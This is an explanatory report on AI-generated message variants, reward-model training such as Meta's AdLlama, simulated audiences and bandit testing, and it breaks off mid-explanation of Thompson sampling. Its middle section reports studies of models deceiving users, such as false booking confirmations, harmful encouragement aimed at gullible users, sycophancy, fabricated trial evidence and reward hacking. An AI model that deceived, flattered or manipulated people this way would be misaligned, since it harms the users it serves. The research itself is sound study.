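# Massively personalized message testing with AI

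## What personalized message testing is and where it came from

Personalized message testing means sending different versions of a message to different people, recording who responds, and using those responses to decide what to send next. Advertisers, charities, political campaigns and fraudsters all do it. The versions, called *variants*, may differ in wording, argument, tone or image. The practice is older than the computer, but for most of its history people had to write every variant themselves, which kept the number of variants small. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have removed that limit because they can write the variants.

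*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a promotional email campaign at Meta that aimed to get more people to open the email. The campaign started with ten emails by human writers. Given one of these, a language model wrote five alternatives. A second, smaller model, which the team had trained on the same advertiser's past tests, ranked them. The language model then used the ranking to criticize the first five and write five more. After many such runs and a human review, the team had 40 AI-refined emails in addition to the ten originals.

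The 50 emails went out to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. In the first batch, every email got an equal share. The software then estimated how likely each email was to be the best and gave the likelier ones more of the next batch, a procedure called a bandit algorithm. The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and AI-refined emails took the top six places. Some of that lead may be due to chance, since 40 AI-refined emails were more likely than 10 human ones to include an outlier. In two further campaigns, a push notification and another email, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

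The process is a loop with five parts: writing the message variants, choosing who gets which, delivering them, measuring the response, and using the results to change what the sender writes or chooses next. At Meta, the team assigned emails at random, without using personal data, and looked for a single winner to send to everybody.

Generative AI made writing messages much easier. A language model can also do some of the updating by reading a table of results and drafting a new round of messages. Delivery still requires a list of addresses or a budget for advertisements. Measurement still requires real people, and Meta's experience shows that predictions are a poor substitute for them. The email that the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd of 50, below the average human email, while the winner had ranked 19th in the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck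 has moved from generating messages to evaluating them. They measured only engagement, so their results do not show whether anyone who opened the email did what it asked.

### Reading an experiment

Suppose a shop emails one offer on Monday and another on Saturday, and the Saturday offer sells more. Its wording may be better, or people may simply shop more on Saturdays. A *randomized experiment* removes this doubt by assigning messages to people by chance. With enough people, the groups will be alike in age, income, mood and everything else, so a clear difference in their responses must come from the messages. An *A/B test* is a randomized experiment that compares two or more variants, each shown to a fixed share of people.

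A test of this kind shows which variant did better, but not whether either did any good. To find that out, the sender needs a *control group*, a randomly chosen group that gets no message or the old one. The fundraising software company Fundraise Up included one when it tried AI-written copy on about 108,000 visitors in early 2026. Fundraise Up's *AI personalized upsell copy* reports that a third of the visitors saw the existing invitation to give monthly, while the others saw AI copy that emphasized either the charity's brand or its cause. The company had hoped the AI copy would raise monthly giving by at least 5%. Instead, monthly giving was 4.15% lower than in the control group, and fewer visitors completed a donation at all.

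Results like these are given either in *percentage points*, which measure the difference between two shares, or as relative changes. A rise from 40% to 42% is a rise of 2 percentage points and a relative rise of 5%. Relative figures sound larger and can hide how small the absolute change is. Meta's 45.1% would mean 9 percentage points if the best human email had an open rate of 20%, but less than 1 point if that rate were 2%. Lee and colleagues give their rates only relative to the average human email, so a reader cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

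When an outcome is measured on a scale, such as agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, researchers can express a message's effect in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points and a message moves the average by 2.5 points, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers use this unit to compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale.

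Tests also need many people to distinguish small differences from chance. Suppose that 20% of people open an email with one subject line and 22% with another. By the usual formula, a sender needs about 6,500 people per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If the outcome is a donation and the true rates are 1% and 1.1%, the sender needs about 163,000 people per variant, or more than eight million for fifty variants. This is one reason senders so often optimize for opens and clicks, which are plentiful, rather than the money or votes they want.

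### Three different gains

"Personalized testing works" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. To see how they differ, suppose a charity has a list of 1,000 past donors and 1,000 newcomers, an old email, and two new emails, A and B. In each group, half of the people who would respond to the weaker new email would ignore the stronger one.

| Who gets what | Past donors who give | Newcomers who give | Share of all 2,000 |
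|---|---|---|---|
| Old email to everyone | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| B to everyone | 60 | 60 | 6% |
| A to everyone | 100 | 40 | 7% |
| A to past donors, B to newcomers | 100 | 60 | 8% |
| To each person, whichever email works on that person | 130 | 80 | 10.5% |

Sending everyone A instead of the old email adds 3 percentage points and requires no data about the recipients. Matching the email to the group adds another 1 point. The last row adds another 2.5 points, but no sender reaches this ceiling because it assumes perfect knowledge of every individual. An ordinary A/B test cannot provide that knowledge because each person sees only one variant. The sender has to email the same people repeatedly and learn from each person's record.

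Meta's campaign produced only the first gain. To study the second, researchers need data on many messages sent to the same people. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) assembled such data from American advocacy groups, which email supporters with requests such as contacting a legislator. The data cover 63,795 recipients and 7,067 email campaigns, enough to separate emails that interested hardly anyone from emails that failed only with particular groups of recipients.

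The third gain is the hardest to demonstrate. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 54 people daily messages encouraging exercise for four weeks. A language model alone produced some of the messages. For others, a bandit algorithm first picked the motivational technique using data about the person. Recipients did not find the messages with this extra step any more helpful. A study of 54 people could easily miss a small benefit, and people may find a message helpful without exercising more, but the result is a reason not to assume that more adaptation makes messages more effective.

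### From coupons to chatbots

Early in the twentieth century, the American advertiser Claude Hopkins used coupons to test his campaigns. Direct-mail firms later ran split tests, mailing different letters to different parts of a list and counting the replies. Email made these tests nearly free and cut the wait for results to hours.

Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign took message testing further than any campaign before it. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), most of the $690 million that the campaign raised online came from fundraising emails, and a staff of about 20 writers produced as many as 18 variants of a single appeal. The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails* describes a test in which the best subject line would bring in $2.5 million and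 the worst less than $500,000. Staff bet on the winners but were, by their own account, bad at predicting them. Winning formulas became less effective as their novelty faded, so the team had to keep retesting.

People wrote the campaign's emails, and the team looked for the best one for each segment of its list as well as the best one overall. MarketingSherpa (2013) explains that the team drew a random test group from each segment, found the winning email and sent it to the rest of the segment. On one October day, the campaign wrote to 166 segments and ran 84 A/B tests, according to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*. The campaign may also have adapted to individuals. In ProPublica's *Reverse Engineering Obama's Message Machine*, the journalist Sasha Issenberg suggests that some people got no email on Thursdays because they had not answered Thursday emails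 before.

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign moved the method to Facebook. Its digital director, Brad Parscale, ran Project Alamo, a San Antonio operation built around a voter database. The Star's *Trump's campaign said it was better at Facebook. Facebook agrees* (2018) carries Bloomberg's account of an internal Facebook paper, which counted 5.9 million versions of Trump's ads and 66,000 of Hillary Clinton's. Many of Trump's versions differed only in small ways, such as whether they had subtitles. His campaign spent $44 million on Facebook from June to November, or about $7 per version, which is far too little to measure the effect of a typical version. It relied on Facebook's software to promote whatever drew a response. The campaign spent 84% of its budget on ads that asked for an action such as a donation, compared with 56% for Clinton's. The count of versions is evidence of efficient fundraising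 and list-building, but little evidence of how many minds the ads changed.

Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm that worked for the same campaign, advertised the more ambitious service of inferring voters' personalities from their data and sending each voter the message most likely to move them. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that the firm had used deception to harvest the data. A Facebook app gave the firm information on some 250,000 to 270,000 people who used it and at least 50 million others, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

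The evidence for the firm's powers of persuasion is much weaker. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, seized the firm's servers and reported to Parliament by letter after a three-year investigation. The ICO (2020) found that the firm had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that its staff worried about their leaders' public statements on its influence. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator judged the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate. The ICO also found no role for the firm in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. It did not clear the firm, though some readers thought it had. It described poor data practices that would probably have brought further action had the firm survived, and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and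 widely misreported. Although the case is good evidence that a political firm can misuse personal data on a vast scale, it is poor evidence that personality targeting wins elections.

Machine-written variants came next. By 2024 Parscale was selling campaigns a platform that used AI to help generate customized emails. *Former Trump campaign manager who used Cambridge Analytica to target Facebook ads* (Burke and Suderman, 2024) quotes his claim that it raised three times as much as a rival product in head-to-head tests. It also reports other consultants' view that most of the platform was old technique under a new label. The consultants had a point about testing and modelling, which campaigns were already doing in 2012, but the number of messages had been limited by how much people could write.

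In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns also let AI converse with voters. A person usually writes the first text message, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), and a bot takes over when the voter answers. One vendor said that 5 to 10% of voters respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The bots record what each voter cares about, and sometimes try to change the voter's mind, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A bot can test and adjust messages within a single conversation, because each reply is a measurement it can use in writing the next text.

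### When testing becomes manipulation

Testing two honest subject lines on two random groups wrongs nobody, but searching for whatever draws the most responses can lead a sender to manipulate people without anyone having decided to. A click or a payment shows that a person responded, but not why. A message that frightens people with a falsehood is therefore judged by the same measure as one that informs them, and whichever draws more responses is used more in the next batch.

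*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. Personal data, AI authorship and emotional language do not by themselves make a message manipulative. A photograph of a real famine, for example, is upsetting but is also a reason to donate. Testing becomes manipulation when the sender adopts a variant that wins because it deceives people, exploits a weakness or bypasses their judgement.

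A charity might test several email subject lines. "Forty beds short this winter" gives the recipient a reason to read on, provided it is true. "Hey", the Obama campaign's most successful subject line, is less innocent because it looks like a note from a friend. But recipients see who is asking for what when they open the email, and they can still decide whether to give. At worst, the line is a small deception about whether to open the email. "Final notice: your account is overdue" is manipulation if the recipient owes the charity nothing, and it might well win a test that counted only opens.

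A gambling company might offer customers a free bet just after they have lost heavily. If the offer draws more bets at that moment because people who have just lost are desperate to win the money back, it exploits a weakness and is manipulative, even if the text is accurate. This is true even if software found the timing from response data and no employee ever thought about it. One way to check for manipulation is to ask whether the offer would work as well with the same customer on a calm day, or with a line added to explain why it came now.

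The case of a political party is harder because each message may look blameless on its own. Suppose the party promises drivers a cut in fuel tax and promises environmentalists a rise. Both groups seem to have a reason to vote for it, but it cannot keep both promises, so it is deceiving at least one group. Telling farmers about farm policy and commuters about trains is different, since the party can carry out both policies and neither group would feel cheated on seeing the other's leaflet. The marketing scholar Jacob Teeny raises an intermediate case in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), in which an AI tool chooses from hundreds of a politician's real statements and shows each voter only the one closest to that voter's values. Every quotation is genuine, but the selection deceives if the omitted statements contradict the one shown. A voter cannot detect this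 from a single message, so someone has to compare the different versions.

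## How AI models write message variants and learn from responses

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the same prompt twice therefore usually gives two different messages. The differences tend to be small, so a sender who wants a wide range of variants also changes the prompt.

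### From one prompt to a thousand messages

Suppose a food bank needs volunteers. Its prompt describes the work, including where and when it takes place, and has blanks for the argument, tone, audience and length. With ten arguments, five tones, five audiences and four lengths, a short script can create 1,000 different prompts and send each one to the model. One prompt might ask for a cheerful text message telling students that they will meet people. Another might ask for a sober 100-word email telling retired teachers how many children in the town go without breakfast. The model may invent that number if the prompt does not include it.

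A sender can also ask for rewrites of a finished message. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected examples for its advertising tool. A large language model and hired writers rewrote existing ads, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten", "empathize" and "pose as a question".

Writing the messages costs very little. If each prompt is 300 tokens long and each message is 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words, a thousand messages take 300,000 input tokens and 150,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from August 31, lists the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the job costs $0.30 plus $0.75, or $1.05. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 would cost $2.10, and both models are half price for customers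 who can wait for the results. OpenAI has charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna since July 30, 2026, so the same job costs $0.24. A model that reasons before it writes uses more output tokens, so the bill may be several times higher, but still only a matter of dollars. Testing is far more expensive, because at 6,500 people per variant, as in the earlier example of two subject lines, testing all 1,000 messages would take 6.5 million recipients.

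A thousand messages will also contain fewer than a thousand distinct ideas. Models learn from existing text, so they give the highest probability to phrases that most appeals for volunteers already use. Developers then train them further on answers that people rated highly, which narrows the range again. If the script sends each prompt separately, the model has no record of the other 999 messages, so nothing steers it away from repeating them. Asking for a warmer tone may change the adjectives but not the argument. A sender can get more variety by asking for a list of distinct arguments first, by including earlier messages in the prompt with an instruction not to repeat them, or by using models from several companies.

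This sameness reduces what a sender can gain from testing, because testing helps only if some variants are much better than the average. If the variants' true response rates follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. But if the 1,000 are so alike that their response rates spread only half as widely, the best one will be only about 1.6 of the original standard deviations above the average, barely more than the best of 10 messages with the original spread.

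### AdLlama, a model trained on clicks

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, but a company that has recorded how people responded to earlier messages can train a model on those responses. Meta trained AdLlama this way for Text Generation, a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad.

The tool's first model was released in November 2023. To make it, Meta's engineers trained Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to reproduce the reworked ads. The training data included no information on which ads people had clicked.

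To add this information, Jiang and colleagues used an existing feature that let advertisers enter several human-written texts for one ad. They paired texts that had run with the same image, title and targeting. The winner in each pair was the text with the higher *click-through rate*, the share of views that led to a click. They kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

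The researchers attribute the difference in clicks to the text because nothing else differed between the versions. That inference is not quite safe, because Meta's delivery software chose who saw each version instead of assigning people at random. Some pairs are also mislabeled because of random variation in clicks. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, and chance alone can easily move that number by eight in either direction.

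The team used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that gives each text a score, r. The scores mean something only in comparison with each other:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If two texts have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.28 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 57%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded winners as well as possible. The team also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which is the task here. On pairs held back from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

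The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. The language model rewrote ads, the reward model scored the rewrites, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the language model so as to maximize this quantity:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y) ]

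Here x is the advertiser's original text and y is the rewrite. The letter π stands for the model in training, or more exactly for the probabilities it gives to all possible rewrites of x, and π₀ stands for the same probabilities in the imitation model from which training began. The average runs over many original ads and over the rewrites that π produces for them. The three terms inside the brackets do the following:

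- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which stands in for clicks.
- KL(π, π₀), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the model has drifted from the imitation model. It is zero when the two give identical probabilities, and it grows as π comes to favour texts that π₀ would rarely have written. The weight β sets how much drift costs.
- length(y) is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and α sets the price of each one.

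Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. They added the drift penalty because a reward model is reliable only for texts like those it was trained on, and a language model that drifts too far will produce texts that score well without being good. Even with this penalty, after a certain point in training, the scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to help choose a version of the model from the training run.

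The formula also helps to explain why trained models repeat themselves. The probabilities that maximize it are proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( (r(x, y) − α · length(y)) / β )

If one rewrite scores 0.28 higher than another of equal length, the reward model predicts a 57% chance that it will draw more clicks. If the imitation model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, a fully optimized model will write the higher-scoring one e^2.8 times as often, or about 16 times. Training thus turns a slight preference in the data into a strong preference in the output. Companies have trained general chatbots with much the same formula, using scores for human approval instead of clicks, so this amplification also affects senders who only write prompts.

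Meta tested AdLlama from February 16 to April 25, 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers, randomly assigning each to either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the standard error that Jiang and colleagues give implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. Dividing all clicks by all views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives rates of 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the imitation model, a gain at the top of that range.

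Better wording may not account for all of the improvement. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8) for the same number of ads, so Meta's software had more versions of each ad to choose from. The trial measures the effect of giving advertisers a better writing tool, but it does not isolate the effect of the words. It also does not compare AdLlama with human copywriters, because the control group had an AI model too.

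AdLlama learned one style for everyone. Its reward model took only the ad's text as input, with no information about the viewer, and was trained on the pooled clicks of everyone who had seen each ad. The 6.7% improvement is therefore evidence for only one of the three gains that personalized testing can bring, a better message for everyone. AdLlama also learned only once, from past ads by human writers, and not from the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues name learning from those results as the next step.

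Like many senders, the team measured clicks instead of purchases because purchases were too rare. A click doesn't mean that a person bought the product or believed the message, and a person whose mind an ad has changed may never click.

### What training on responses teaches a model

AdLlama's training objective penalizes length but not falsehood, so if false claims draw more clicks, the language model will learn to write more of them. At Meta, the advertiser who reads the suggestions can catch false claims. The trial measured clicks, views, ads and variations, so it cannot show how often this was necessary. Several other experiments have measured how training on an audience's reactions affects a model's honesty.

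*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a chatbot learning to deceive users from their ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings to a chatbot that admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling users that the booking had gone through, or suggesting that they might not want to travel after all.

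In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to take drugs, steal or do something else harmful. At first, all users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in this small group and gave everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that the user was gullible.

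Nobody had instructed the model to sort its users. It received the most thumbs-ups when it gave each kind of user the answer that kind rewarded, and the conversations contained enough clues to tell the two kinds apart. Training on responses can thus match messages to groups without any targeting plan, provided that the model's input reveals something about the recipient. AdLlama could not have learned to do this because its input revealed nothing about the recipient.

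The usual safeguards mostly failed. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour remained. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The model that had singled out the 2% scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training.

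A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal, which probably amplified the shift. The update also changed other things, including the use of memory, so the case does not show how much the ratings contributed. A/B tests can also mislead, as this one did. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

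Commercial and political senders care less about ratings than about beating their rivals. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates that competition. Two open models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with invented biographies, who compared two messages on the same subject and chose one. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the messages that most readers chose. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The models then wrote messages on 1,024 new subjects in each field, and GPT-4o checked every message against its source. The table gives the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

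| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

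False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were prompted to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. One post changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The figures in El and Zou's abstract sound more dramatic than those in their table. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but no actual sales took place. The 6.3% is a win rate of 56.3% minus the 50% expected by chance, and the two figures come from different training methods. The largest relative increase, 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, is a rise of about 3 percentage points. Qwen's increase in the sales task was roughly four pitches in 1,024. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar facts instead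 of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections showed no average change.

Because both experiments used simulated audiences, the main open question is whether real people reward falsehood as readily. A simulated shopper cannot feel that the watch case is not silicone, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims, which could weaken the effect. In the therapy experiment, the researchers decided that some users would reward harmful encouragement, so their result shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and the 2% result supports them.

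In El and Zou's one check with people, participants compared product descriptions by Llama before and after training. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), they said the trained model's text would make them more likely to buy. This is very close to the 55.9% in the simulation, which suggests that simulated readers are a fair guide to which descriptions people like. But the participants spent no money, and the check does not show that the false claims caused their preference. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political conversations with real people give better evidence on that question. There too, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

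Work published in 2026 has clarified the mechanism, mostly still with simulated audiences. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to argue for conviction in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, who reported a probability of convicting after each turn. The reward was the rise in that probability. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence not on the list counted as fabricated. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller of two Qwen models gained 49 percentage points before training and 86 after it, while fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

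Wei and colleagues then examined which methods of persuasion were associated with larger shifts in belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind ranked near the top, but logical argument also did well. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie, because as training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false. But even when the researchers trained them to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models used about as many manipulative methods as before.

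Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each manipulative method that a judge model found in the prosecutor's arguments, which cut the number of such methods per trial by more than half. Pressure on the juror declined more than distortion of the facts. But training with the penalty raised the shift in belief by only about a quarter, whereas training without it had raised the shift by three quarters in the smaller model and more than doubled it in the larger one. The best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness came from first showing the models examples of honest argument by a stronger model. A sender who cares about honesty can therefore reduce manipulation considerably, but one who cares only about results has no reason to do so.

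Such training does not always lead to deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business goals changed how often a model lied by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. A second model lied 21% of the time before training on business-directed examples and 23% to 25% of the time after, a difference that could also be chance. The runs were short and few, and other training methods may have larger effects, according to the paper. The study also found that training on examples graded for deception could make a model's lies more successful without making them clearly more frequent, so an audit that only counts lies would miss the change.

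How much better a model persuades human readers after training on responses is also uncertain. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues and measured how far their attitudes moved. The researchers started with a version of Llama they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained it on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim, much as Meta had used pairs of ads, but this added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference in data may explain the null result, since their pairs came from a single public collection of rated arguments, while Meta had 7 million pairs with thousands of views behind each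 text. If the amount of data made the difference, training on responses will favour large platforms, and most other senders will gain more from good prompts and ordinary tests.

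## How software chooses which message to send to whom

A sender with a thousand variants can choose between them by predicting how people will respond or by sending them and counting responses. Prediction costs a few dollars and uses up no recipients. Sending is slower and more expensive, but it measures what people actually do. The two methods work well together because even a poor prediction can help cut a thousand variants to the ten or so that an ordinary test can handle.

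### Simulated audiences

A sender can predict responses by having a language model play the audience. The prompt describes a person, shows two messages and asks which would persuade that person more. Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, did this with appeals to wear masks and keep a distance during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wrote 153 variants, each with one of 17 core statements. The variants mentioned another county in one of two ways or not at all, and ended with a success story, a failure story or nothing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played five personas, ranging from someone who defies health mandates to someone who fully complies, and compared a sample of 4,250 of the 11,628 possible pairs.

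The researchers then gave the same task to 2,040 people, who had each picked the persona that suited them best. For all five personas, the model's ranking of the 23 message components closely matched the human ranking. Studying one persona cost $15.48 with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with $1,200 for 400 recruited participants. The researchers tested a second set of 153 messages, about voting, only on the simulated audience.

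The match is less impressive than it sounds. Participants said which of two messages was more persuasive, but the study didn't measure whether either message changed what they did. All five personas also liked much the same things, namely detailed local statistics and success stories, so a model that ignored the persona would probably have done nearly as well. Every group, including the strongest opponents of mandates, preferred the longest and most detailed statement, which gives little reason to write a different message for each. Das and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tailoring makes messages more effective, and they describe the strongest opponents as preferring minimal information.

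A stricter check is to have a model predict the results of randomized experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and human forecasters did no better. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in an account of the version published in Nature that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones gave better predictions than either alone. Bickley also describes a test of misuse in which GPT-4 tried to identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination,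 a task a model may perform even if it refuses to write such posts.

Other studies have found that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found this in three foreign-policy experiments with individuals and groups, and recommend using simulation to decide which treatments to test. Models can also underestimate an effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used old headline tests from the news site Upworthy to measure the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. Questions lowered the click-through rate by about 0.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a fall of 0.045 points, and correcting its predictions with results from real tests brought the estimate to between 0.056 and 0.079.

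The correlation of 0.85 comes from experiments on many subjects, with treatments ranging from useless to strong. Ranking fifty versions of one email is harder, because they all make the same request and differ only slightly. The evidence that AI can make such close comparisons is much weaker. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Tyler Dooskin (2026) had the model Gemini 3 Flash pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests of web pages from screenshots. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI evaluations of web pages, so it stood to gain from a good result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.14. On the tests with statistically significant winners it scored 0.11, which could be luck. A model that cost 2.8 times as much did no better, and 15 human experts scored about zero.

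Dooskin also explains why vendors can quote much better figures. Collections of A/B tests favour successes, and in this one the new version of the page had won 76% of the time. A rule of always picking the new version would therefore have been 76% accurate, even though it ignores what is on the page. Repeating the question does not help much. In a follow-up on fresh tests, the model's simulated panel was unanimous in 33 cases and right in 76% of them, while the simple rule would have been right in 94%. An earlier, independent run had given the same verdict in all 31 of these cases that it covered. The model was consistent because it applied the same assumptions about good design each time, including some that were wrong.

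A vendor may instead show that its simulated customers answer surveys much as real customers do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic answers also predict the effects of messages well. They had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 kinds of climate message. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person, about the same as simple regressions. But the models misjudged the effects of the messages by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions. The comparison favors the regressions, because they had learned from real responses, which a sender lacks before a test. A greater worry for senders is that choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers made the estimated effects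 less accurate in eight cases out of nine.

The errors were largest for actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real ones do. A sender who wants donations or votes therefore has less reason to trust a simulation than a sender who wants agreement.

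### From A/B tests to bandits

Upworthy was known for testing its headlines on readers. An editor wrote several for each article, and the website showed each one to an equal share of visitors, then showed everybody else the one with the most clicks. In one test, three headlines for an article about gas drilling in New York each got about 2,700 views. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks, a call to help keep the state free of fracking drew 19, and one that presented Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to catastrophe drew 34. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) uses 17,681 of these tests to compare methods of choosing which headline to show.

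The weakness of such an A/B test is that many visitors see a losing headline, as two thirds did in the example. To be surer of the result, an editor must show the losing headlines to even more people. News goes stale within a day or two, so few readers may be left to see the winner by the end of a long test.

A bandit algorithm reduces this waste by changing the shares during the test. The most common version is *Thompson sampling*. Suppose that variant A has had 12 clicks from 400 sends and variant B has had 20 from 400. The observed click rates are 3% and 5%, but with so few clicks the true rates are uncertain. If the software began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the results now make a rate of roughly 2% to 5% plausible for A and 3% to 8% for B. In the notation of statistics, the two rates follow these distributions:

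A: Beta(1 + 12, 1 + 388)  B: Beta(1 + 20, 1 + 380)

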